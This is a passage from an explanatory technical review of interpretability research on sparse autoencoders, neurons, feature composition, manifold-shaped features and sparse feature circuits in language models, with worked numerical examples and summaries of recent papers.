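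Language may also be unusually easy for SAEs to interpret, even when the model is random. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. A sparse method can isolate a word like "serendipitous" even in an untrained model because the word is rare in text, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare in the same way.

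Given Heap and colleagues' results, a good explanation score can no longer count as evidence that a model learned a concept, because it shows only that the label fits the text that activates the latent. Interventions provide better evidence, because a random transformer predicts text too poorly for any latent to make it write coherently about the Golden Gate Bridge. Heap and colleagues tested only one model family, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

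### The neurons' own dictionary

Even if a latent reflects something the model learned, the SAE may have been unnecessary. An MLP already produces its output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + …

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, and w_j is its column in the MLP's output matrix. Apart from the bias, this has the same form as the SAE's decoder equation, but the columns come from the language model's own training and the activations can be negative. Researchers trained separate dictionaries because the neurons seemed impossible to interpret.

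In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which became a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

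Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one meaning comes to respond to related ones, and the last may have nothing visible in common with the first. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". thezvi's *I Can See Everything* reproduces an extract about another neuron, which was active on words beginning with "pr", on some Bengali, and on base64 strings that decoded to "pr" words.

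Cammarata blames poor architecture and weak tools for most of the remaining confusion. He and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron is mainly active on the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages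 and steam engines.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports that in 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. He now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have just one main meaning.

The sample is large enough that chance would move the result by only about four percentage points either way, but the two figures measure different things. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write explanations and tested how well they predicted a neuron's activations, so a neuron with a single meaning could fail because GPT-4 described it badly. The 2026 figure is a judgement about whether a neuron's meanings belong together, made with much better AI tools. A neuron with one main meaning and several related ones could pass this test and still fail the 2023 one. Rescoring the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method, with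 a current explainer, would show how much of the increase comes from better explanations.

### What clean neurons would mean for SAEs

If Cammarata is right, the case for training SAEs on MLPs weakens more than the case for training them on the residual stream. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, two ideas that researchers often conflate. A neuron is polysemantic if it seems to have several meanings, and this can occur without superposition, which concerns a whole layer.

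The residual stream of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, and all 307,200 neurons add their vectors to it, so those vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. A researcher who looks at the stream after many layers still has to work out which directions are present in the sum, and most public SAEs were built to do this. Researchers can instead record the neurons' activations in every layer, where the contributions are still separate.

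### Objections and further measurements

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He said its definition of a single meaning is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A concept as broad as "pointed things" can be fitted to a great many inputs after the fact.

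He also doubts that readable neurons would fully explain a network. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The same objection applies to SAE latents, and SAEs also leave part of each activation vector unreconstructed.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models.

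Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint about definitions. He thinks the exact percentage matters little, and that the reason several things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable as a research programme, but whether a neuron has "one main job" is still a judgement, and another rater might disagree.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses measurements instead of this judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. It first switches off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each token, which raises the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports ignoring weak activations, which are the hardest to explain for both neurons and latents.

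Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode, because a mode depends on the neuron's role in the computation. This makes the definition rely less on a reader's imagination, although a researcher still decides how finely to divide the modes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

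AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron is strongly active, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
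- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because a random passage is usually unrelated to the neuron. The simulation is more demanding because it checks whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's activity that the rest of the model depends on. Few SAE labels have been tested in a similar way.

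The sparsity result comes from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post from late November, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Each neuron may be easier to name in a large model, but explaining any one prediction involves more of them.

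Neurons do better in direct comparisons with SAEs than the older literature would suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for circuits, the sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. This removes one advantage that SAEs were assumed to have, but a short list of neurons is useful only if someone can also say what each one does.

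Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study that problem by looking at how neurons affect the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have only one effect on the output.

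These results mean that SAE researchers can no longer assume that neurons are unreadable, particularly when citing ratings from 2023. The results don't show that neurons are better units than latents. A fair comparison would use the same explainer, range of activations and tests of effect on the output for both kinds of unit.

### Latents against probes

SAEs also have alternatives that are not designed to explain the whole activation vector. For example, a developer who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples can look for a latent that is active on the harmful ones, or use the examples to train a linear probe.

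In principle, a probe with enough data should be at least as good as any single latent of a ReLU SAE. Such a latent is active when

(encoder vector · x) + bias > 0

which is a rule that a linear probe could also learn. The probe can choose any direction, while the SAE offers only the directions that training happened to produce. Absorption makes the latent's position worse, because a latent for a general concept may be silent on some instances.

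An SAE could still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, since choosing among existing latents takes less data than learning a new direction, and a classifier that combines several latents is not limited to a linear rule. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing classifiers built on latents with ordinary ones when examples were few, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong, or test data differed from training data. The latents gave no consistent advantage over strong baselines. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that ordinary probes for harmful intent generalized better to unfamiliar data than probes built on latents, which was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

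Companies that use these methods seem to have had similar results. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast episode, two Goodfire employees discuss why SAE latents sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also reports that SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. That is a second-hand summary, but the direct comparisons support it.

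### Latents against prompts

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, compares methods for detecting a given concept and steering towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

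Some of the steering gap comes from how researchers choose latents. A label based on activating texts is a poor guide to a latent's effect, as with the "primary school" latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* discarded latents with a low output score, which improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods. This ranks SAEs higher among methods that edit activations, but it doesn't make them a better choice than a prompt when a prompt would work.

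Steering with a latent can support a claim about its direction, even when it is an inefficient way to control the model. Prompting a model to write about bridges doesn't show which internal variable was involved.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the negative results on SAEs and the enthusiasm for them concern different tasks. Probes, prompts and difference in means all require someone to specify the concept first. An SAE produces candidate concepts without labels, so they can include ones that nobody thought to look for.

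For example, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent without starting from a theory about toxic characters. Once a concept like this has a name, a researcher can collect examples of it and train a probe that may detect it more reliably than the latent does.

The random-network control matters more for claims about a language model than for claims about documents. Peng, Movva and colleagues also recommend SAEs for the social and health sciences, where researchers may want to know what distinguishes two sets of documents. A latent that picks up a real pattern in the documents is useful even if a random network would have revealed the same pattern. A claim that a language model represents the concept needs further evidence from the trained model, such as an intervention.

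The argument for using sparse autoencoder latents for discovery also applies to neurons, which need no labels and no additional training. To compare the two, researchers would need to run a search like that of Wang and colleagues once over latents and once over neurons, and see which finds more unsuspected causes of a behaviour.

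## How the active latents combine within one activation

An SAE's decoder adds up the columns of the active latents, each scaled by its activation. The labels may not combine in the same way, even if every label is right. For example, if latents for tools, gardens and the colour yellow are all active on a token, the model may not be representing a yellow garden tool. That interpretation assumes that an activation vector is a set of independent properties, often called a "bag of features".

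### Does a yellow shovel keep the latents of a shovel?

If properties are independent, adding one should activate new latents and leave the others active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests this by comparing sets of active latents. Suppose latents 1 to 5 are active on "shovel" and latents 6 and 7 on "yellow". The simple view predicts that the union of the two sets, latents 1 to 7, is active on "yellow shovel". If latents 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 are active instead, five of the seven expected latents are present, along with one unexpected latent. Two of the five "shovel" latents are missing, a lost-latent rate of 40%.

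Bolik and colleagues first tested this on synthetic 50-dimensional activation vectors, built from up to 100 nearly perpendicular features that occurred independently. They compared the latents active on a pair of features with the union of the latents active on each feature alone. The overlap was typically between 80% and 100%. Narrow SAEs did worse, mainly because some latents in the union were not active on the pair. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 features, some SAEs closely matched the union even though they had fewer latents than there were features. An SAE can therefore represent features together with roughly the same latents it uses for each alone, at least when the features are independent and add linearly.

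TopK SAEs can't satisfy the rule, whatever the language model does. If K is 50, exactly 50 latents are active on "shovel" whether it stands alone or follows "yellow", so every latent that the adjective activates must replace another.

For the test on real language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains of phrases, each starting from a noun and adding as many as five compatible adjectives. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun. In "yellow shovel", the adjective comes first, so attention can bring information about "yellow" into the vector for "shovel". They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

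In Gemma 3 270M, the noun typically lost 20% to 60% of its original latents, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives. The other models showed similar trends. With one adjective, the share lost rose with depth and levelled off at around 50% in the later layers. Further adjectives raised it by roughly 20 percentage points in total, but the first adjective usually made the largest difference. The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence than the others because its SAEs use TopK.

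### Where the lost latents went

A latent that is inactive at one layer may have been active earlier. To check, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE for the layer where the loss occurred to the activation vectors of all earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active before, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. In Llama it was about 40% throughout, and in Mistral about 80%. The model may therefore have represented many of these properties and finished using them by that layer. This assumes that a direction learned at one layer means the same thing at earlier ones.

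Bolik and colleagues also examined the lost latents' pre-activations, the values the encoder computes before the activation rule. A pre-activation near zero means the vector contains little of what the latent detects. A strongly negative one means something in the vector points away from the latent's encoder vector, which they interpret as suppression. About 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier in Gemma 3 270M had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones, so these latents seem to have faded rather than been suppressed.

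Mistral is the exception, with almost all of these latents in the negative group. The cutoff may explain part of this difference. For JumpReLU SAEs such as Gemma's, "near zero" means within the latent's own learned threshold. Mistral's SAEs have no such threshold, so Bolik and colleagues used 0.1.

Interference between overlapping directions, a known problem with SAEs, could explain some of the latents that switch off when an adjective modifies a noun. To simulate it, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of decoder directions to the noun's activation vector. In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the simulated losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real ones increased with depth.

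The other candidate explanation is absorption, in which a latent for yellow tools might replace the one for tools in general. Bolik and colleagues think absorption doesn't fully explain the trends, because the Gemma SAEs showed the same trends as the others despite being trained with a Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption. However, this comparison is indirect, since the SAEs trained without this loss belong to other language models.

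Some of the lost latents may also have switched off correctly. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows an article, while in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective. A latent for nouns directly after "a" should be active only in the first sentence, so its loss is not evidence about whether the model still represents a shovel. This explanation would fit the finding that the first adjective matters most. The lost-latent rate also gives every latent equal weight, however weakly it was active. A control that changed the wording without adding a property would show how much of the loss is due to the change in meaning.

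The experiment therefore rules out the literal union rule for these SAEs, but it doesn't show that half of the model's information about shovels disappears. It also makes overlap between sets of latents a questionable measure of similarity in meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap of their latents, the groups usually matched human categories no better than groups based on the cosine similarity of whole activation vectors. The overlap was also almost unrelated to how typical people judge a member to be of its category (they judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for example).

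### Which property belongs to which object

Even if every latent stayed active, a plain sum would leave out how the properties are related, which is called the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector and a capybara vector gives the same result in either order, so the sum can't represent which animal is on top. Similarly, the sum of "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" is the same for a red cube beside a blue ball as for a blue cube beside a red ball.

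Language models can answer questions about such scenes, so they must store the relations somehow. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several proposals for how a network could do it. One is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

r = A x + B y

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal below, and A and B are fixed matrices. Let the duck be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose A leaves a vector unchanged, while B swaps its first two entries with its last two.

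| Scene | A x | B y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Capybara on duck | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The two scenes now have different vectors, even though the model still combines their parts only by addition. Each matrix acts as a slot where the model can write any animal. The slots in this example use separate coordinates, but in a large space they can overlap, as features do in superposition. Attention heads do something similar when they multiply information from other tokens by a matrix and add the result to the residual stream.

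An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn one column for "duck on top" and another for "duck below". Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features, because they represent one concept in different roles. In the example, the two duck columns are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero even though they are related. With 1,000 animals and two roles, the dictionary would need 2,000 columns. Finding a single matrix that maps many columns onto their counterparts would be strong evidence that a model works this way, and would help researchers organise the dictionary.

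Echo features could be another reason a latent that detects a concept is a poor choice for steering. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous token into the current one through a matrix A. If toxicity in the current token has direction v, then toxicity in the previous token has direction A v. If every training prompt ends in a harmless word that follows a toxic one, a classifier trained on the last token will learn A v. But the model's next word may depend mainly on v, in which case subtracting A v would have little effect.

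Another proposal relies on a transformer having a separate vector for each token. The vectors for "red" and "cube" could both carry one identifier, and those for "blue" and "ball" another. Wattenberg and Viégas report that Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for this, in which a certain low-rank matrix gives nearly the same result for two tokens that belong together. The identifiers only need to differ within a text, so they could be practically random from one text to the next. An SAE would then have no recurring direction to learn, and a latent that did respond to an identifier would have no fixed meaning. The context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, which seem to track whatever topic is current, may be latents of this kind.

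An older proposal is to multiply the vectors instead of adding them. The outer product of x and y is a table of every entry of x times every entry of y, and swapping x and y gives a different table. For vectors with 2,304 entries, the table has 5.3 million, so a network would have to compress it. Each ordered pair of features would then have its own direction, so for 1,000 features there would be a million directions. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to learn while the combination is too rare. Tests for multiplicative codes in real networks have had mixed results.

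Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and it is mostly an open question which of these mechanisms large language models use. But if a model used any of them, a list of active latents would not fully describe a scene. For the red cube, a researcher would also have to know which latents belong to which slot, or compare the vectors of several tokens.

### Weekdays on a circle

The simple view also assumes that each property has a single direction and varies only in strength along it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) look for features that need several dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts. Dog breeds could be parts that don't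 occur together, since a dog is normally of one breed. Points on a circle can't be split either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

An SAE cannot represent a circle with a single latent. A few decoder columns can span the plane, but most points then need two active latents. The sparsity penalty favours placing more columns around the circle, so that one active latent is usually enough for each point. With seven evenly spaced columns in a plane, neighbouring columns have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and this similarity is a sign that the columns represent a circle.

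Engels and colleagues therefore searched for multi-dimensional features by grouping decoder columns with high cosine similarity. For each group, they reconstructed activation vectors from its latents alone, projected these reconstructions onto the directions of greatest variation, and looked for shapes that can't be split into lower-dimensional features. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

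The circles also seem to matter to the computation. Engels and colleagues report intervention experiments in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used them to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Labelling seven latents "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would be accurate but would miss the circular arrangement that makes this arithmetic possible.

It is less clear whether points between the days represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late hour moved the vector for a weekday slightly towards the previous or next day, which suggests a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activation vectors for each weekday, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the model's layer 2 vector along it in equal steps. The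 output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states.

They also combined each weekday with 22 times of day. The time moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as the times of day did. Moving the vector towards the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure. The difference between late and early hours has a part that lies outside the circle, and a push of the same size along that part changed the prediction by one to two hours. In excerpts from web pages, the vectors formed seven clusters with mostly empty space between them.

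For weekdays, a dictionary with one latent per day may be a better description than a continuous circle, as long as it also specifies the order of the days. We can't assume that the model can represent every value along a curve just because the curve passes through a set of activation vectors.

### Counting characters along a curve

Some quantities take many intermediate values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) study how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

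Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns latents shared by several layers. On one prompt, they noticed a latent that seemed to be active when the line had 35 to 55 characters and another when it had 45 to 65. They computed the average activation of every latent at each character count and found ten that rose and fell smoothly, each over its own range. For most character counts, two of the ten are active together.

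Together, these two latents are more informative than either alone. When both are active, their labels, "35 to 55" and "45 to 65", narrow the count to between 45 and 55 characters. The ratio of their activations narrows it further. Suppose the latents peak at 45 and 55. Equal activations would indicate a count of about 50, while a much stronger activation of the first would indicate one closer to 45. A researcher who records only which latents are active, as in the shovel experiment, discards this ratio.

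Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten decoder directions lie along the curve, and weighted sums of neighbouring directions reconstruct it well, apart from slight kinks near the directions themselves. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would leave little room to tell 150 values apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use far too many dimensions.

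Linear regression predicts the character count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A curve in six dimensions can produce this fit if it rises steadily along one direction, so a linear probe alone would not have revealed this structure.

Two interventions support the interpretation. Removing the subspace of the curve raised the model's loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the vector within the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ten latents and the curve describe the same thing, and that the curve is often simpler to work with. They call the added complexity of describing it in many small pieces a "complexity tax". To draw the curve, however, they had to know which quantity to measure, and they found that quantity through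 the latents.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

Any account of how the latents combine leaves out whatever they fail to reconstruct. This would matter less if the reconstruction error were only random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests the error for structure by training a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation vector.

A linear map can predict SAE error from the input when the error comes from a direction the SAE has not learned. Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the SAE has learned only the decoder column (1, 0). It reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0) and (3, 4) as (3, 0), so the errors are (0, 1) and (0, 4). Both errors contain just the second entry of the input, so a linear map can predict them perfectly. Errors that the SAE introduces are harder to predict, because they depend on which latents cross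 their thresholds.

In real SAEs, the map could predict part of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* explains this by proposing that much of the error consists of linear features the SAE hasn't learned yet. The predictable part was smaller for larger dictionaries, as we would expect if they had learned more of these features. This explanation also fits Leask and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones.

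The error probably contains other structure besides missing features. In the character-count example, the reconstruction follows the curve less exactly near the columns, so the error depends on the count even though the dictionary has latents for it. A list of active latents can thus omit a property or represent it slightly inaccurately. In both cases, the later layers receive the original activation vector, which still contains the difference.

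### A decoder with interaction terms

One response to these problems is to let the decoder represent combinations directly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder but add terms for pairs and triples of latents to the decoder:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + λ_2 Σ f_i f_j d_ij + λ_3 Σ f_i f_j f_k d_ijk

The first sum is the same as in an ordinary SAE. In the second, each pair of latents has its own column d_ij, scaled by the product of the two activations. The third does the same for triples. Training sets the weights λ_2 and λ_3, and if both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

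The main example is "Starbucks". Suppose a latent for stars has activation 2 and a latent for coffee has activation 3. The ordinary part contributes 2 d_star + 3 d_coffee, and the pair adds its own column scaled by 6λ_2, where 6 is the product of the two activations. If either latent is inactive, the product is zero and the pair adds nothing. An ordinary SAE would need a separate "Starbucks" latent to add this extra vector, and the list of active latents would no longer show any connection with coffee.

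Storing a column for every pair is impossible in practice, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and in GPT-2 small each column would have 768 entries. Koromilas and colleagues instead build all the pair columns from a small set of shared directions, typically 64. Each latent has one number for each shared direction. A pair's column is the sum of the shared directions, each weighted by the product of the two latents' numbers for that direction. This adds only about 3% to the size of the SAE for GPT-2 small, but it confines the combined contribution of all pairs to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space.

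Koromilas and colleagues trained ordinary and polynomial SAEs on four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, using three sparsity methods. They tested how well the single best latent could classify texts by subject, sentiment, language and similar properties. The polynomial SAEs had higher F1 scores in all 12 comparisons, by 8 points on average. The gain was largest for GPT-2 small and smallest for Gemma 2 2B, where it ranged from 0.7 to 4.7 points.

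The learned interactions reflect more than how often latents occur together. The strength of a pair's interaction correlated at only 0.06 with how often both latents were active, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of activations in an ordinary SAE. Random weights would also produce a low correlation, so this doesn't show that the interactions represent meaning. Koromilas and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction by how well the interaction matched the combined concept. About 12% scored above 0.9.

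The extra terms may not capture how the language model combines features. If the activation vectors contained many multiplicative combinations, a decoder with product terms should reconstruct them better. Its squared error was lower in only three of the 12 comparisons, all with Matryoshka SAEs, and higher in seven. The better classification scores could mean that training with a more flexible decoder produces cleaner latents, which would be useful but would not show how the model combines features.

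The products don't solve the binding problem either. The reconstruction depends only on the latent activations, so two texts with the same activations get the same reconstruction, whether "star" and "coffee" form a name or just appear together. Products are also the same in either order, so a pair term for "duck" and "capybara" can represent that both are present, but not which one is on top, unless the encoder already has separate latents for the two positions.

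The steering experiment doesn't test the interaction terms. For 27 concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the decoder directions of two latents, d_i + d_j, to GPT-2's residual stream and measured how highly the model ranked a word for the combination. With latents for Canada and oil, for example, the target was the Keystone pipeline. The directions from the polynomial SAE raised the target's average rank more than those from the ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. Since the added vector left out the pair's own column, d_ij, this result suggests that the polynomial SAE learned better individual directions. To test the interactions, researchers would have to add d_ij and check whether it moves the model towards "Keystone" more than d_i + d_j does.

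## How latents in successive layers produce an output

The latents active at one layer affect which latents are active at later layers and, in the end, which token the model predicts. For the simplest route between two latents, the weights and one activation are enough to calculate the effect.

### One latent's contribution to another

An active latent i stands for the vector f_i d_i in the residual stream. This vector is still part of the stream when a latent j at a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector, e_j. Latent i's contribution to that dot product is

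f_i × (d_i · e_j)

Suppose latent i has an activation of 2, and the dot product of its decoder vector and latent j's encoder vector is 0.4. Latent i then contributes 0.8 to latent j's input. If everything else in the residual stream contributes 0.5, the total is 1.3, which exceeds latent j's threshold of 1, so latent j is active. It would be inactive without latent i, because 0.5 is below the threshold.

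A latent's contribution to a token's logit has the same form, but with the token's unembedding column in place of e_j, as in the logit projection. If the dot product of d_i with the column for "Austin" is 1.5, an activation of 2 contributes 3 to the "Austin" logit before the final normalisation.

Latent i can also affect a latent at a later token, because attention heads copy information between tokens. A head multiplies the earlier token's vector by a fixed matrix and by an attention weight, the share of its attention that goes to that token. If latent i has an activation of 2, the head's matrix turns d_i into a vector whose dot product with e_j is 0.6, and the attention weight is 0.5, then the contribution to latent j is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

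### Why MLPs block the calculation

The formula covers only latent i's direct effect on latent j. Latent i also changes the input to every MLP in between, and an MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and latent i adds 0.8 to the input, the output rises by between 0 and 0.8, depending on the rest of the input.

| Input from everything else | Output without latent i | Output with latent i | Effect |
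|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The latent's activation is the same in each row, but its effect ranges from zero to the full 0.8. A decoder direction usually affects many neurons at once, so no single number describes the connection between an SAE latent before an MLP and one after it.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps to activate another latent after the MLP. An experiment on one text can show that this happens in that text, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether the Polish-surname latent would have it in every text. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but loses information about each one.

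### Sparse feature circuits

Because the effect varies, one approach is to estimate it separately for each text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this for Pythia 70M, using SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. It represents each activation vector as the sum of its active latents and the reconstruction error, and treats both as parts of the model's computation.

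Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model reads "The teacher" or "The teachers", and the measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To find a latent's exact effect on m, a researcher would run the model on "The teacher", set the latent's activation to its value for "The teachers", and see how m changes. That takes a separate run for each latent. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them together:

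estimated effect = (change in m per unit of f_i) × (f_i on "The teachers" − f_i on "The teacher")

Suppose a latent for singular nouns has an activation of 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation lowers m by 0.2. The estimated effect on m of changing the activation from 3 to 0 is −0.2 × (0 − 3) = 0.6, a shift towards "are".

This estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the two values. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most of the model but too low in the earliest layers, so they used gradients from ten points between the values instead of one. They estimated the effect along each connection in a similar way, then discarded every latent, error term and connection whose estimated effect was below a chosen threshold, leaving a sparse feature circuit.

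To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every part is at its average. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reached more than half of the full model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500. The comparison flatters the latents, because a single error node can carry all the information that an SAE missed at that point. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance fell severely. Arora and colleagues' more recent finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents also makes the gap look less general than it did in 2024.

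Circuits small enough to read explain less of the model's behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes with two routes. On one route, latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural promote matching verb forms in general. On the other, latents that detect the end of the relative clause help move that information to where the verb will come. The circuit is a sensible account of how the model could solve the problem, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

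### Editing a profession classifier

The same method can change what a model does. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia 70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

The circuit for the classifier's decisions contained 67 latents. Marks and colleagues examined the texts that activated each latent and the tokens it affected, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

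| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
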